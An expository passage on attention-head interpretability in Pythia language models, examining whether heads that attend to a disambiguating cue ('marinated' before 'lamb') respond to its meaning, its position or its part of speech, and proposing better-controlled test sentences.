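The other check uses heads in layers 4 to 6, which can't have affected the vectors at layer 3 because those vectors depend only on layers 1 to 3. If the attention scores of some of these later heads predict R² at layer 3 as well as those of Heads (3,1) and (3,2), the regression is picking up a shared trend. The scores that Rivière and Trott collected would be enough for this check.

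### Modifier–noun order

A third check looks for other abilities that improve at the same time. Rivière and Trott included one such test. They took each noun sentence, swapped the modifier and the noun, so that "wooden beam" became "beam wooden", and computed

$$\log \frac{p(\text{original sentence})}{p(\text{swapped sentence})}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. The result is positive if the model prefers the normal order. They did this for the separate training runs of 14M, described below, and found sharp changes at steps 512, 1000 and 2000, at about the time when disambiguation improved.

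This score predicted R² much better than the training step did. To compare the two, Rivière and Trott used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The difference was more than 700 in favour of word order. For two regressions with the same number of parameters and $n$ observations,

$$\Delta\mathrm{AIC} \approx n \ln \frac{s^2_{\text{step}}}{s^2_{\text{order}}}$$

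where each $s^2$ is the variance that a regression leaves unexplained. Nine runs with 154 checkpoints each give about 1,400 observations. A difference of 700 then means that word order left about 40% less variance unexplained than the training step did. That is a real advantage, but less dramatic than the 700 suggests, and the checkpoints are again not independent.

The result makes it harder to tell what the heads do. A model can prefer "wooden beam" to "beam wooden" just by learning that English puts adjectives before nouns, without distinguishing a beam of timber from a beam of light. Yet this preference tracks R² closely, so a head whose attention also tracks R² may have more to do with modifiers and nouns in general than with senses.

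Rivière and Trott suggest that changes in the query and key matrices of specific heads improve both abilities. This is plausible because a model has to relate the modifier to the noun to use "marinated" to choose a sense of "lamb", and the same connection could help it learn their order. But the two abilities could also develop side by side, because 14M learns a lot in its first 2000 steps. The correlation doesn't favour either account. If disabling Head (3,2) reduced R² but left the preference for "wooden beam" intact, we would have some reason to think that the abilities depend on different parts of the model.

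### The same search in nine other training runs

Everything so far about Heads (3,1) and (3,2) comes from a single training run. The Pythia developers also released nine versions of 14M with different random seeds. Rivière and Trott repeated the search in all nine, at all 154 checkpoints.

Heads from different training runs can be compared by their attention scores, since a score from "lamb" to "marinated" means the same thing in every run. Comparing the runs' vectors coordinate by coordinate is meaningless, because two runs can store the same information along different directions. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) therefore compares heads across seeds by their attention scores, and warns that some common methods of comparing the vectors can mislead.

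R² rose sharply at about the same checkpoints in all nine runs, although its final value varied. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest, but in both cases its attention to the cue changed most between steps 1000 and 2000.

In all nine runs, the strongest head was in layer 3 or 4 of the network's six layers. If the layer were random in each run, this would happen only about once in 20,000 tries, so the concentration in the middle layers is clearly not an accident. Nine runs are too few, though, to say much about how often each layer contains the strongest head.

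A head's number within its layer has no such significance. All heads in a layer read the same vectors, and the model adds their outputs together. Swapping the matrices of heads 2 and 4 in layer 3 would therefore leave every later vector unchanged, so "head (3,2)" identifies a head only in this model.

The repetition shows that the strongly attending heads in the original 14M model were not a fluke of its starting weights. It doesn't address the shared trend, which is present in every run. It also can't separate the cue's meaning from its position, since all nine runs used the same sentences. Rivière and Trott repeated only the search across seeds. Their later experiments, which change the sentences or disable heads, use the main releases of 14M and 410M.

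### What counts as the same mechanism

Suppose the head that attends most strongly to the cue is in layer 3 in one run and layer 4 in another. Whether the two heads are the same mechanism depends on how we define "same". Trott distinguishes five respects in which components of two models can correspond. The last column shows how each applies to the heads that attend most strongly to the cue in the nine runs of 14M.

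| Respect | What has to match | Evidence for the cue-attending heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Similar attention scores; no test of their effects across seeds |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | A close match, between steps 1000 and 2000 |
| Positional | Where it is, by layer number or relative depth | Layer 3 or layer 4 |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | Not examined |
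| Configurational | The region or geometric structure it occupies, for instance among the model's weights | Not examined |

For Trott, two heads must at least do the same job to count as the same mechanism, even if they appear at the same time in the same layer. Heads that do the same job in different layers might still count. He argues that comparing heads in other respects, such as timing and layer, can add confidence that they match and help describe how models differ. Induction heads do well by this standard. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths. By definition, they also all work with a previous-token head.

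For the cue-attending heads, the developmental match is weaker evidence than it seems, because other changes happen in the model at around the same time. Trott notes that several kinds of specialised circuit begin to form after about 2 to 10 billion tokens, and the cue-attending heads appear at the start of that range.

His own case study illustrates the difficulty. He measured 1-back attention in nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, using sentences from ten English stories instead of RAW-C. Strong 1-back attention generally appeared at around step 1000, after about 2 billion tokens. In larger models, it appeared slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. In the 14M runs, the strongest 1-back heads were in layer 3 or 4.

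The heads that attend to the previous word in ordinary stories appear at about the same time, and in the same two layers, as the heads that attend to "marinated" in the lamb sentences. We would expect this if they were the same heads, though it doesn't prove that they are. The replication across seeds gives no reason to think that these heads attend to words based on their meaning. Trott also points out that he measured only where the 1-back heads attend, which is necessary but not sufficient to establish what they do.

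### Multilingual models and Spanish cues

Trott and Rivière (2026) later asked, in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, whether attention to the cue could explain why some models disambiguate better than others. They compared ten English, ten Spanish and four multilingual models from the BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa families. For English they used RAW-C, and for Spanish SAW-C, a similar collection with 812 sentence pairs.

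The cue comes after the target in the SAW-C sentences, so Trott and Rivière chose only bidirectional models. Their results therefore come from models with a different design from Pythia's. They acknowledge that these models are also fairly small and old; the largest has about 560 million parameters.

Multilingual models did worse in both languages. R² at their best layer was about 0.22 lower after adjusting for model size and language. To explain this, Trott and Rivière considered whether multilingual models crowd their vectors into a narrower cone, attend less to the cue, or split more words into several tokens.

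In English, the multilingual models attended to the cue as much as the others did, measured by either the average or the maximum attention across a layer's heads. In Spanish, the maximum was lower in multilingual models, particularly in later layers. The average differed in the same way, but by less.

Some of the Spanish result could come from the tokenizer. The multilingual models split cues and targets into more pieces, which lowers the score if Trott and Rivière averaged over the pieces. They do not describe how they handled split words in this step. But the multilingual models also split more words in English, where attention didn't drop, so this explanation would work only if the splitting was worse in Spanish.

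When Trott and Rivière put all three factors into one regression, knowing that a model was multilingual no longer improved the prediction of its R². They take this to mean that the three factors account for the gap. But the coefficient for attention was negative, meaning that with the other factors held constant, more attention to the cue went with *lower* R². Multilingual models attended less to the cue in Spanish, so by this regression their attention should have made them slightly better at disambiguation. Including attention may improve the statistical fit, but a lack of attention to the cue can't explain why these models do worse.

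The negative sign surprised Trott and Rivière as well. They suggest that better models may spread disambiguation over more heads, or that the maximum is a poor measure. There is good reason to suspect the maximum, because in RAW-C a single head that always attends to the previous word is enough to produce a high value, however well the model separates the senses. This regression also compared finished models, whereas the one for Pythia-14M followed a single model through training. An association can be positive within one model's training and negative between models, so the attention score can't serve as a general measure of how well a model uses the cue.

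### Whether attention explains behaviour

Trott and Rivière connect their result to an older dispute about attention in general. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined recurrent networks trained on tasks such as text classification. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of how much each word mattered, and that very different weights could produce practically the same predictions. They argued that if a network would classify a film review the same way while attending to other words, we shouldn't explain its classification by the words it attended to.

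In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each example while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A trained network has to produce its weights by a rule that works for every input. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. A simpler model guided by these weights did worse than one guided by the original weights, so the original weights did contain useful information about the words. They also argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation, since attention might offer a plausible account without being the only possible one.

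The transfer to Pythia is not exact, because a recurrent network of that kind has one set of attention weights just before its output, while Pythia-14M has 24 heads whose outputs pass through further layers. But two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests carry over easily. One compares the learned weights with uniform ones, and the other checks how much the weights vary between random seeds. Head (3,2) does well on the first, with a weight of 0.76 on the cue, compared with 0.20 under uniform attention. Across seeds, the exact layer varies, but strong attention to the cue develops at about the same time in every run. A head that attends to whatever word comes before "lamb" would do just as well on both tests.

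## Testing whether a head follows the cue or its position

Head (3,2)'s average score of 0.76 in Pythia-14M comes entirely from sentences in which the cue is the token just before the target, so the head may attend to whatever word is in that position. To check this, Rivière and Trott compared each head's attention to the cue with its attention to previous tokens in general, and put extra words between the cue and the target.

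### How a head can attend by position alone

If queries and keys reflected only the words themselves, they would match equally well at any distance. Pythia adds information about distance through rotary position encoding, as *Pythia* (2023) reports. This method takes the coordinates of each query and key two at a time, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. In "She liked the marinated lamb", the arrows for "lamb" turn five steps and those for "marinated" turn four. The angle between them changes by one step, as it would for any two neighbouring words anywhere in a text. For a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$, the dot product is

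$$q_t \cdot k_s = \sum_{m} A_m \cos\bigl(\theta_m (t - s) + \varphi_m\bigr)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the angle pair $m$ turns per token, $A_m$ is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and $\varphi_m$ is the angle between the arrows before they turn. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest turns about 1/10,000 of a radian.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows how a head can use this to find the previous token. Every token gets the same key, and every query is that key rotated by one step, so the two line up exactly when the key is one token back. The table shows the attention from "lamb" in an invented head with a single pair of coordinates and $A = 5$, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$.

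| Token | Tokens back | Attention if the pair turns 1 radian per token | Attention if it turns 0.01 radians per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamb | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| marinated | 1 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| the | 2 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| liked | 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| She | 4 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The fast pair gives "marinated" 83% of the attention and would give any other word in that position the same. The slow pair can't distinguish neighbouring positions. In a longer sentence, the fast pair alone would also wrongly attend to the token seven back, which would line up almost as well because a full turn is about 6.3 radians. Real heads combine pairs with several speeds, which all line up at only one distance.

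Barbero and colleagues found a previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that made unusually heavy use of the fast pairs. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, report many heads that attend at a fixed distance in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some of these heads attend to a token more than 500 places back. Their queries and keys point in nearly the same direction for every token, so the words hardly affect where the heads attend. The pattern persisted when the researchers replaced normal text with randomly generated prompts.

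That last result suggests an easy test for Pythia. A researcher could run random tokens through the 14M model and measure Head (3,2)'s attention to the previous token. If the attention stays near 0.76, we don't need the meaning of "marinated" to explain the head's score on the lamb sentences.

Slow pairs are better suited to comparing content, because a query and key that match well still match when they are many tokens apart. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma uses slow pairs much more than fast pairs overall. Some models also leave part of each query and key unrotated. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes a model that rotates only the first 25% of the coordinates, so the others can compare content at any distance. A head can therefore use position and content together.

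A head can respond to a particular token only when it is in a particular position. In Gemma, for example, one head attends from the "m" in "I'm" to the apostrophe just before it. If the previous token isn't an apostrophe, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text instead. A head in Pythia could likewise attend to the previous token only when that token modifies a noun, and it would score highly on every RAW-C noun sentence.

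### Subtracting attention to the previous token

In their first test, Rivière and Trott averaged each head's 1-back attention over all the tokens in a sentence and subtracted the average from the head's attention from target to cue. Here is the calculation for two invented heads:

| Attention | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| liked → She | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| the → liked | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| marinated → the | 0.75 | 0.30 |
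| lamb → marinated | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 1-back average | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Cue score minus average | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Head A attends to the cue more than Head B does, but it attends similarly to every other previous token. Head B attends to the cue much more than to other previous tokens, so a general tendency to attend to previous tokens doesn't fully explain its score.

The average includes the attention from "lamb" to "marinated", which makes the difference smaller. If a sentence has $n$ neighbouring pairs, $c$ is the cue score and $\bar{b}$ is the mean of the other pairs, then

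$$c - \frac{c + (n-1)\,\bar{b}}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,(c - \bar{b})$$

With four pairs, the measured gap is three quarters of the real gap and always has the same sign. For Head B, the real gap is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and the table shows 0.30.

The causal mask also affects the baseline. "Liked" can attend only to "She" and itself, while "lamb" can attend to all five tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would put 0.50 on "She" from "liked" but only 0.20 on "marinated" from "lamb". Its 1-back average would be 0.32 and its difference −0.12, although it has no preference for or against the cue. The test is therefore somewhat too strict for targets at the end of a sentence, so passing it is slightly stronger evidence that a head follows the cue.

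For each head at each checkpoint, Rivière and Trott computed the difference for every sentence and tested whether the mean was above zero, correcting for the number of tests. In 410M, 11 of the 384 heads passed, including (1,11), (1,14), (6,5) and (23,8). In 14M, they name (3,1) and (3,2) in the text, but according to a figure caption, only (3,2) remains significant at the final checkpoint. Both statements can be true if (3,1) passed earlier in training but not at the end.

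A head can pass the test with only a small difference. Suppose the difference for a head averages 0.02 over the 336 noun sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the sentences were independent, the t-statistic would be $0.02 \times \sqrt{336} / 0.10$, or about 3.7, which is strong statistical evidence for a very small preference. For head (3,2), the average difference would be more informative than the p-value. The head's 1-back attention changed at around step 2000, in a pattern that Rivière and Trott say strikingly resembles the rise of its attention to the cue. So a good part of its 0.76 attention to the cue may be ordinary 1-back attention, even though the test found an additional preference for the cue.

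It is also unclear what the extra attention responds to. The baseline pools attention from a verb to a pronoun, from an article to a verb and from an adjective to an article, none of which resembles attention from a noun to its modifier. Any head that links nouns to adjacent adjectives would therefore pass the test. Rivière and Trott recognise this and suggest that the surviving heads may specialise in modifiers before nouns.

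The single-sense control "She liked the marinated pork" would be a fairer baseline, because it also has a noun attending to its modifier. Suppose a head's attention is 0.76 from "lamb" to "marinated", 0.75 from "pork" to "marinated" and 0.50 on the pooled average. Rivière and Trott's subtraction would give 0.26, but the comparison with "pork" would give 0.01, so nearly all of the apparent preference for the cue would be a preference for modifiers in general.

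The extra attention might not come from the cue, since the baseline changes both the attending word and the attended word. A head might attend to the previous token more strongly from nouns than from articles. Comparing "She liked the marinated lamb" with "She liked the lamb" would help check this. If "lamb" gives "the" as much attention in the second sentence as it gives "marinated" in the first, the cue is not responsible for the extra attention.

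### Inserting "sort of"

For the second test, Rivière and Trott separated the cue from the target with a phrase that adds little meaning, as in "friendly sort of lamb" or "gaseous kind of atmosphere". They measured attention from the target to the cue in 310 such sentences. A head that always attends to the previous token should now attend to "of", while one that follows the cue should still attend to "friendly", now three tokens back.

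In 14M, only Head (3,1) continued to attend to the cue, and its attention developed over training much as it had on the original sentences. Head (3,2) attended mainly to "of". In 410M, several heads still attended to the cue at the end of training, including (1,7), (1,14), (6,4) and (24,8). Head (1,14) is the only one that Rivière and Trott name as passing both tests, but they don't list all the heads that passed either test.

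The altered sentences also had an effect that neither explanation predicts. Several heads in layers 1, 2 and 4 of the 14M model attended substantially to "of" but had mostly ignored the cue when it was in the same position. These heads can't be simple previous-token heads. Rivière and Trott suggest that the heads may respond to properties of the word itself, such as how common it is.

### What the two tests say about Head (3,2)

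The results for the two candidate heads in 14M are almost opposite:

| Head | More attention to the cue than to previous tokens in general, at the end of training | Attends to the cue across "sort of" |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | No | Yes |
| (3,2) | Yes | No, mainly to "of" |

The simplest reading is that position largely determines where Head (3,2) attends, while the words affect how strongly. It generally attends to the previous token, and somewhat more when a noun follows its modifier. Gemma's apostrophe head is similar but more selective, since it does not attend to a previous token of the wrong kind, while Head (3,2) still attends to "of". On this evidence, Head (3,2) does not search the sentence for the word that settles the sense.

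A head that follows position may still contribute to disambiguation, since copying from the previous token is enough to bring the meaning of "marinated" to "lamb" in the original sentences. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) describe heads that depend on both position and content. They trained a small model with one head per layer on sequences in which a number gives how many places to step back and the answer is a letter. Some heads attended the right number of places back even before the letter had arrived there, but they copied the token only once it was a letter.

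Head (3,2) may still use the cue even though its attention moves to "of". It is in the third layer, so a head in an earlier layer could copy information about "friendly" to "of", and Head (3,2) could then bring it to "lamb". Measuring the distance between the representations of "lamb" after "friendly sort of" and after "marinated sort of" would show whether the information arrives by any route. Researchers can't calculate a new R² without human ratings of the altered sentences, but they can still compare same-sense with different-sense pairs because adding "sort of" doesn't change the sense of "lamb".

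With "sort of" in between, head (3,1) still attends to "friendly" from three tokens away, so it can't be a pure previous-token head. But it might attend to any recent adjective or content word, which would include the cue. Its failure in the subtraction test at the end of training is only weak evidence against it, because a head that attends to content words can also have high 1-back attention, for example from "the" to "liked", and this raises the average that the test subtracts.

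### What else changes with "sort of"

Inserting "sort of" increases the distance between the cue and the target from one token to three. It also changes the grammar, because "friendly" now modifies "sort" and "lamb" belongs to a phrase that begins with "of". The word just before "lamb" changes too, from "friendly", which is fairly uncommon, to "of", one of the most common words in English. If a head no longer attends to the cue, any of these changes could be the reason.

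The attention score can also fall because there are more tokens to share it. The invented head from the first attention table gave "marinated" 0.73. Suppose "sort" and "of" each have a scaled dot product of 1, like "the", and the match between "lamb" and "marinated" stays exactly the same. The score falls to

$$\frac{20.09}{27.53 + 2 \times 2.72} \approx 0.61$$

This head would look slightly less robust even though its response to the cue had not changed. A fair comparison would use another word in the same longer sentence.

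### A better design

A researcher could vary distance without changing the grammar by adding modifiers that fit either sense. "Scottish" and "cheap" might do for "lamb", although human raters should confirm that neither word favours the meat or the animal. The three sentences below contain the same words and differ only in the cue's position:

1. She liked the cheap Scottish marinated lamb.
2. She liked the cheap marinated Scottish lamb.
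3. She liked the marinated cheap Scottish lamb.

Reordering the three adjectives doesn't change the number of competing tokens or the word frequencies, and all three still modify "lamb". Some orders sound less natural than others, so the design needs many words and several neutral modifiers. It also needs a comparison sentence with a neutral modifier in the cue's usual place, such as "She liked the Scottish lamb".

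These are the predictions for four kinds of head:

| The head attends to | "marinated lamb" | "Scottish lamb" | "marinated Scottish lamb" | "marinated sort of lamb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the previous token | "marinated" | "Scottish" | "Scottish" | "of" |
| the previous token if it modifies the noun | "marinated" | "Scottish" | "Scottish" | neither "marinated" nor "of" |
| any modifier of the noun | "marinated" | "Scottish" | both modifiers | neither "marinated" nor "of" |
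| the word that settles the sense | "marinated" | no strong preference | "marinated" | "marinated" |

Only the last three columns can distinguish the four kinds of head. Head (3,2)'s behaviour with "sort of" fits the top row best. Head (3,1)'s behaviour fits the bottom row, but a head that attends to any recent adjective would behave the same way. The "Scottish" sentences would distinguish these two possibilities.

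Real heads will often fall between these types, so a graded measure is useful. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, propose one based on swapping parts of the input. A head behaves positionally if its attention stays in the same places after the swap, and symbolically, or by content, if its attention moves with the swapped material. They express each behavior as a cosine similarity. The next table applies the calculation to invented heads and the phrases "marinated Scottish lamb" and "Scottish marinated lamb". Each bracket lists the attention to the first modifier, then the second.

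| Invented head | Before the swap | After the swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows "marinated" | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Attends to the previous token | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.7) | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Attends evenly | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both scores are needed because a head that attends evenly gets the maximum positional score and the maximum symbolic score. Urrutia and colleagues proved that a head can get both maximums on the same input only by attending evenly.

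In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, early layers were more positional and late layers more symbolic. The test used a list of 256 facts such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. Heads also behaved more symbolically when the answer was near the beginning of the list and more positionally when it was near the end. A researcher should therefore be careful about labelling a Pythia head from sentences in which the cue is always close to the target.

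By layer 3, "marinated" may have picked up information from the words before it, so its key can change when the swap test moves "Scottish" in front of it. Swapping the two words' vectors just before they enter the head, instead of the words themselves, would avoid this.

### Keeping positions apart in circuit discovery

Position also causes problems for automatic searches that don't start from attention scores. These searches look for "circuits", small sets of a model's components and connections that are enough to perform a task. They estimate how much each connection affects the output, often by adding up its effects at all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that adding across positions can cause.

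Adding up a connection's effects across tokens can cause two errors. First, opposite effects can cancel. If a connection has an effect of +5 at "lamb" and −5 at "the", its total is 0 and the search discards it. Second, the total can overestimate a connection that has a small effect at every token, ranking it above one that has a large effect at a single token. We would expect a large effect at a single token if a head were important only between the cue and the target.

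Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2 on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should predict "Mary". For each error, they ranked the model's connections with a method that suffers from it and one that doesn't, then compared the top 1% of each ranking. For both errors, the two rankings disagreed on about 17% of these connections, compared with only about 4% when they applied a single method to different parts of the data.

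Their method estimates effects separately for each position, or for each pair of positions when a head moves information between tokens. In GPT-2, on a task about years, it found circuits that reproduced the model's answers about as well as the older method's circuits did, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Some of that reduction comes from how they count connections, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each connection at every token, even where it does nothing.

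The method is most useful for the lamb sentences because it estimates separate effects for a head's query, key and value. A pure previous-token head attends to whatever word comes before, so replacing the key at "marinated" with the key from "friendly" would leave its attention unchanged. Replacing the value would change the information the head brings to "lamb". A large effect from the value and almost none from the key would therefore indicate that the head finds the cue by position but still transfers its meaning. Haklay and colleagues estimate these effects with gradients, which is much faster than replacing every vector in turn but only approximate.

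One method combines sentences of different lengths by dividing each into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. A language model can choose and apply the labels. When it was given some information about which tokens mattered to the model under study, its labels worked about as well as labels designed by people.

The spans must come in the same order in every sentence. A researcher could combine "friendly sort of lamb" with "friendly Scottish lamb" by labelling the words between "friendly" and "lamb" as filler. But "Scottish marinated lamb" and "marinated Scottish lamb" have their spans in different orders, so they would need separate analyses. This is inconvenient because comparing these two phrases is the best way to separate the cue from its position.

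### Heads outside the test sentences

Even well-designed test sentences cover only a small part of what a head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text. Earlier work at the company had found that one of these heads helps track the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head also attended between the pieces of long words and between the two pieces of a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". The researchers think this one head does several unrelated jobs.

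Another head first drew attention for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to copy whatever earlier content the model had marked as relevant, including multiple-choice answers. A narrow test can therefore miss a head's other functions, as with the line-width head, or describe a general function too specifically.

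We could be misreading Heads (3,1) and (3,2) in either way. For instance, Head (3,2) might join the pieces of split words, which would also produce high 1-back attention but have little to do with modifiers. Following Luger and colleagues, we could check this by running the heads on ordinary text and looking at the token pairs with the most attention. If most of Head (3,2)'s strongest pairs were pieces of the same word, we would have to describe it differently, even if its scores on the lamb sentences stayed the same.

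A third head shows that ordinary text isn't sufficient either. Its strongest examples involved places and people, with no obvious rule connecting them. The researchers then wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. This pattern hadn't been apparent in the natural examples, many of which still didn't fit it.

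In one of those natural examples, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a score of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the score fell to 0.08. The head was responding to information stored at the "a", not to the word itself. Head (3,2)'s attention to "of" might have a similar explanation, and the attention score alone can't rule that out.

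## Testing whether a head depends on the cue's part of speech

A head that only links nouns to their modifiers could do well on RAW-C's noun sentences, but it would miss the cue in "He swung the bat", where the verb determines the sense of "bat". A general disambiguation head should use both kinds of cue.

### Heads with grammatical preferences

Some attention heads attend disproportionately to certain parts of speech. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran Wikipedia sentences through the smallest GPT-2 and measured what share of each head's attention went to each part of speech. They excluded attention to the first token of a sentence, which took 57% of the total on average. One head gave nouns 43% of its remaining attention, against a mean of 21% over all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave more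 than double the average share.

A head's attention also depends on the part of speech of the attending word, although less than on that of the word attended to. For 7 of the 16 parts of speech, Vig and Belinkov found a head in which more than twice the usual share of attention came from words of that type.

They also measured the share of each head's attention that connected words in a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. The highest score among GPT-2's 144 heads was 42%, from a previous-token head, although they had expected heads that attend by position to do badly. Neighbouring words in their text were grammatically related 42% of the time, so a head could get the top score by attending to the previous token, without using grammar.

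Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, included a baseline for this. They took the word that a head attended to most as its guess at a grammatical relation, and compared its accuracy with always guessing the word at one fixed distance. These are four of their results for BERT:

| Relation | Attention measured | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and direct object | object to verb | 86.8% | 40.0% (two words to the left) |
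| Verb and subject | subject to verb | 58.5% | 45.5% (next word) |
| Adjective and noun | adjective to noun | 75.6% | 68.3% (next word) |
| Noun and noun modifier | modifier to noun | 70.4% | 70.2% (next word) |

The head for direct objects clearly does more than attend to the word at a fixed distance. It attends from "bat" to "swung", which is the direction Pythia would need. When the attending word wasn't a noun, this head mostly attended to a marker that BERT uses to separate texts. For noun modifiers such as "baseball", the best head was practically no better than always choosing the next word. The bottom two rows don't transfer directly to Pythia, because its causal mask prevents "marinated" from attending forward to "lamb", but they show how hard it is to tell a modifier head from one that attends to the neighbouring word.

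Later work has found similar specialisation in other models. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) reviews evidence of heads that match subjects, objects, adjectival modifiers and adverbial modifiers. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) reports five heads in Qwen3-4B that attend more to verbs than to other words. The word that got the most attention from these five heads was the verb in 22 of 24 cases (91.7%), but the sample is small and the paper says the check isn't rigorous.

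A head with a clear grammatical preference may still have little effect on the model's predictions. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four GPT-2 heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. Earlier researchers had selected these heads because the heads found the subject at least 10% more often than a baseline that guesses the word before the verb. In a sentence that begins "The woman by the window is", the nearest noun isn't the subject. Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend from "is" only to "window", then checked whether GPT-2 gave a higher probability to a continuation like "dusty" than to one like "amused".

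They scored the preference on a scale where 1 matches the predictions after "The woman is" and 0 matches those after "The window is". The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still treated the woman as the subject. The effect on this score wasn't reliably larger than that of redirecting four random heads, but it was reliably larger on a second measure that used the model's predictions for every possible next word. Information about the subject probably also reaches the verb by other routes.

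### Verb cues and noun cues in Pythia

To test part of speech, Rivière and Trott wrote 360 sentences of two types. In one, a verb determines the sense of a noun, as in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case". In the other, a subject noun determines the sense of a verb, as in "The glass was broken" and "The promise was broken". They measured each head's attention from the target to the cue, as before. They don't say how many sentences are of each type, but RAW-C has 84 ambiguous nouns and only 28 ambiguous verbs, so the results for noun cues, where the targets are verbs, are probably based on far fewer target words.

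In the 14M model, almost entirely different heads attended to the verb cues and the noun cues. Most were in layer 6, and they overlapped little with the original candidates. The one possible exception was Head (3,1), which attended to noun cues at around step 1000.

These heads are in layer 6, the last layer of 14M, so they can't have contributed to the separation at layer 3, where the model does best. Earlier heads could already have copied information about "swung" to "the" or directly to "bat", so a low score in the earlier layers doesn't prove that 14M doesn't use the verb before the last layer.

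In the 410M model, Heads (1,7), (1,14), (4,7) and (6,10) attended to the cue whether it was a noun or a verb. Rivière and Trott took the lower of each head's scores for noun and verb cues, and these four heads scored well above the others. Heads (6,5) and (23,11) attended clearly more to noun cues, and Heads (4,4) and (11,2) clearly more to verb cues.

### What changes besides the part of speech

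The new sentences differ from the original ones in several ways at once:

| Sentence | Cue's category | Distance from target | Relation | Target's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She liked the marinated lamb | adjective (sometimes a noun, as in "baseball bat") | 1 token | cue modifies target | noun |
| He swung the bat | verb | 2 tokens | target is the cue's object | noun |
| The pond was drained | noun | 2 tokens | cue is the target's subject | verb |

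If a head attends to "marinated" but not to "swung", the reason could be the cue's part of speech, its distance from the target or its relation to the target. For Head (3,2), distance is enough to explain the difference. In "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of", the word just before the target, so we would expect it to attend to "the" in "He swung the bat", regardless of how it treats verbs.

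Distance alone is a poor explanation for head (3,1)'s failure here, because the head attended to "friendly" from three tokens away and "swung" is only two tokens away. The result also counts against the idea that this head attends to any recent content word, since "swung" and "pond" are both content words. Some preference for adjectives, or for words that usually modify nouns, fits its behaviour best.

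The separate sets of heads in 14M are harder to interpret because the attending word's part of speech changes along with the cue's. In "He swung the bat" a noun attends to a verb, and in "The pond was drained" a verb attends to a noun. Rivière and Trott describe the heads as attending to verbs or to nouns, but one set might instead be active at nouns and the other at verbs, like BERT's direct-object head, which did little for other words. The preferences of (6,5), (23,11), (4,4) and (11,2) in the larger model have the same problem.

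### Changing one property at a time

"Marinated" can be a modifier or a verb without changing its form, and "lamb" needs no article. A researcher can use this to vary the cue's role and its distance independently:

| Role of "marinated" | Directly before "lamb" | Two tokens before "lamb" |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier | She liked Scottish marinated lamb | She liked marinated Scottish lamb |
| Verb | She very often marinated lamb | She often marinated Scottish lamb |

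All four sentences have five words, and "lamb" means the meat in each. With countable nouns, a bare plural works the same way, as in "He swung bats".

Suppose that two invented heads give "marinated" these attention scores:

| Invented head | Modifier, 1 back | Modifier, 2 back | Verb, 1 back | Verb, 2 back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to modifiers | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attends to the previous token | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

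Comparing "marinated lamb" with "swung the bat" is like comparing only the first and last columns of scores. Both heads drop from 0.70 to 0.10 between those columns, so we need the two middle columns to tell the heads apart.

Other pairs of sentences isolate other properties:

| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| "the wooden bat" and "the baseball bat" | the cue's category |
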